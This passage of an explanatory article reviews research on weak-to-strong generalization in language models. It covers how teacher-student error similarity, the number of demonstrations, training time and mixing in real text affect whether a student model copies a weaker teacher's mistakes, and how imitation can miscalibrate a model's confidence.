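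The score corrects for chance because accurate models often agree simply by being right. In a basic version, two unrelated models that are each 90% accurate would both be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so they would be expected to agree on 82%. If they actually agree on 91%, *κ* is (0.91 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.5. Goel and colleagues' version also uses the models' probabilities and counts two different wrong answers as disagreement.

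One study paired four teachers of 1 to 3 billion parameters with three students of 7 to 9 billion and trained each pair on 15 of the language tasks from Burns and colleagues' study. Students gained less when their mistakes were more like the teacher's, with a correlation of −0.85 between similarity and gain. This was partly because teachers and students with similar mistakes also had similar accuracy. Controlling for the accuracy gap left a much weaker but still statistically significant correlation of −0.35. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion with a theoretical model, in which the gain increases as teacher and student become less similar, even when the teacher's errors come from misleading cues in its training data.

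Goel and colleagues also sorted the test questions by whether the teacher was right and whether the strong model would be right after training on correct labels. Where the teacher was wrong but the strong model would have been right, the student (the strong model trained on the teacher's labels) answered correctly 71.9% of the time. It repeated the teacher's error the other 28% of the time, since these tasks have only two possible answers. Where the teacher was right but the strong model would have been wrong, the student answered correctly 42.2% of the time. Students therefore learned some things from their teachers that they did not learn from correct labels.

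The teachers in this study were weak mainly in size. After Goel and colleagues trained them on correct labels, they were on average 4.1 points more accurate than the untuned students, which scored 75.1%. The trained students reached 82.5% against a ceiling of 86.3%, so the performance gap recovered was about 0.46. A small chat model writing general demonstrations would usually have less to teach a strong student.

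Errors that only the teacher makes can pull a student below its prompted baseline. Errors they share limit how much the student can gain, but it would have made those anyway. A weak teacher from the student's own model family might therefore do less harm than an equally accurate one from another family, but also teach it less. Goel and colleagues did not test this on written responses, but they compared 130 models on two sets of multiple-choice questions and found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. The trend was stronger among instruction-tuned models.

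### When more demonstrations make the student worse

If a student with unlimited data becomes a copy of its teacher, a smaller data set may produce a better model. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Zeinalpour and Najafi, 2026) analyzes this in linear regression, where the teacher and student have the same capacity and both train until they fit their data exactly. When inputs have 100 dimensions, 100 teacher-labeled examples give the student enough information to reconstruct the teacher completely, but with 40 examples it can learn only the part of the teacher that lies in a 40-dimensional subspace.

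Losing the other 60 dimensions can help, because the student tends to keep the directions in which inputs vary the most. The student outperforms the teacher if those directions hold most of the useful signal and the others hold more of the teacher's error. If inputs vary equally in all directions, the student loses signal and error in the same proportion and can't improve on the teacher. Too few examples can also leave the student with too little signal, so an intermediate number may work best.

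In their second setting, the student is larger than the teacher, and either the number of examples or the student's size, whichever is smaller, can filter out errors. Increasing the other is mostly harmless. If both exceed the number of input dimensions, the student again copies the teacher exactly, no matter how much larger it is. Zeinalpour and Najafi also cite a large 2025 study of language models by Busbridge and colleagues, in which adding examples from a teacher eventually removed the student's advantage over it.

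Training time can also affect whether the student copies its teacher's errors. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) analyzes a simple neural network that learns from a weaker one. With plenty of data, the student corrects wrong labels early in training, but training for too long can make it worse again. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) calculates how large the early advantage can be. In the best case, the student's error scales as the square of the teacher's, so cutting the teacher's error to a tenth would cut the student's to about a hundredth. With other stopping times or more complicated targets, the improvement can be smaller or disappear.

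A developer can't use these theories to choose a number of demonstrations, because a language model has no obvious equivalent of the 100 dimensions. Bansal and colleagues' result with five and 35 unfiltered solutions per problem fits the pattern the theories predict, but their teacher was not weaker than the students.

A developer can also limit the teacher's influence by mixing in better data. Lu and Liu (2026), in *Strong Teacher Not Needed?*, did this during pretraining, where the student matched a teacher's probabilities for each next token while also learning from real text:

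$$\text{loss} = (1-\alpha)\,\text{loss on real text} + \alpha\,\text{distance from the teacher}$$

The student had 1.7 billion parameters and trained on 50 billion tokens. A teacher with 0.7 billion parameters, trained on 30 billion tokens, raised the student's average accuracy on 15 tests by about half a point from a baseline of 40.1%, a relative gain of 1.3%, but it made the student slightly worse at predicting text. When the teacher had trained on only 10 billion tokens, the student got worse on every measure, even with *α* at 0.2, the lowest value that Lu and Liu tried with a teacher.

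Weaker teachers generally needed a lower *α*, because the student had to rely more on real text. Lu and Liu tried six values for each teacher and reported the best result on each measure, which probably makes the small gains look somewhat larger than they are. Their teachers also supplied probabilities for every possible token, which contain more information than a written response. The comparison is still useful because tuning a model only on weak demonstrations is like setting *α* to 1, with no better data to correct the teacher. A small set of good demonstrations might correct a weak teacher as real text did in these experiments, though Lu and Liu did not test instruction tuning.

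### When teacher and student know different things

A demonstration can be harmful even if every statement in it is true. *Behavior cloning is miscalibrated* (Gao, 2021) argues that a model trained to imitate a demonstrator also copies the demonstrator's confidence, which is wrong for a model that knows more or less than the demonstrator. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, made a similar argument in 2023. The Decoder illustrates it with a question about the title of the Han Solo spin-off film. If a model doesn't know that the answer is *Solo*, training on the correct answer teaches it to produce a title whether or not it knows one. Training on wrong answers can instead teach a model to withhold what it knows. Schulman said the problem also arises when other models write the training data.

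Suppose a teacher can answer 70% of a set of obscure questions and says "I don't know" to the rest, while the student can answer only 40%. The demonstrations show the student that an assistant answers most questions of this kind, but not what knowledge the teacher relied on. If the student learns to answer 70% of the questions, it will be guessing on at least 30% of the set. If instead the teacher can answer 40% and the student 70%, a student that copies the teacher's habits will decline 60% of the questions, including at least 30% of the set that it could have answered correctly.

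A strong student should more often be able to answer questions that its weak teacher can't than the reverse, but both cases can occur in the same data set. A small model trained on recent news or a specialist subject may answer questions that a larger one can't, and Goel and colleagues' teachers were sometimes right where their students would have been wrong. Many weak chat models also rarely say they don't know. When they guess, the student learns to give wrong answers to questions it could get right, which is worse for the user than declining.

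The imitation studies offer only indirect evidence that a more knowledgeable teacher trains its student to guess, because the conversational format could also explain LLaMA's drop in score on Natural Questions. A cleaner experiment would train one copy of a model on questions the model can answer and another on questions it can't, in the same format, and then count each copy's false answers to new questions.

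No one seems to have directly tested the claim that a less knowledgeable teacher trains its student to withhold knowledge. A GPT-3.5 Turbo answer that promised rhymes but listed none looks like an example, but Somerstep and colleagues did not count such empty answers separately from false ones. A proper test would need a weak teacher that either answers correctly or responds "I don't know", so that its demonstrations contain no false statements to copy. The test would measure the share of questions that the student answered correctly before training but declines afterwards.
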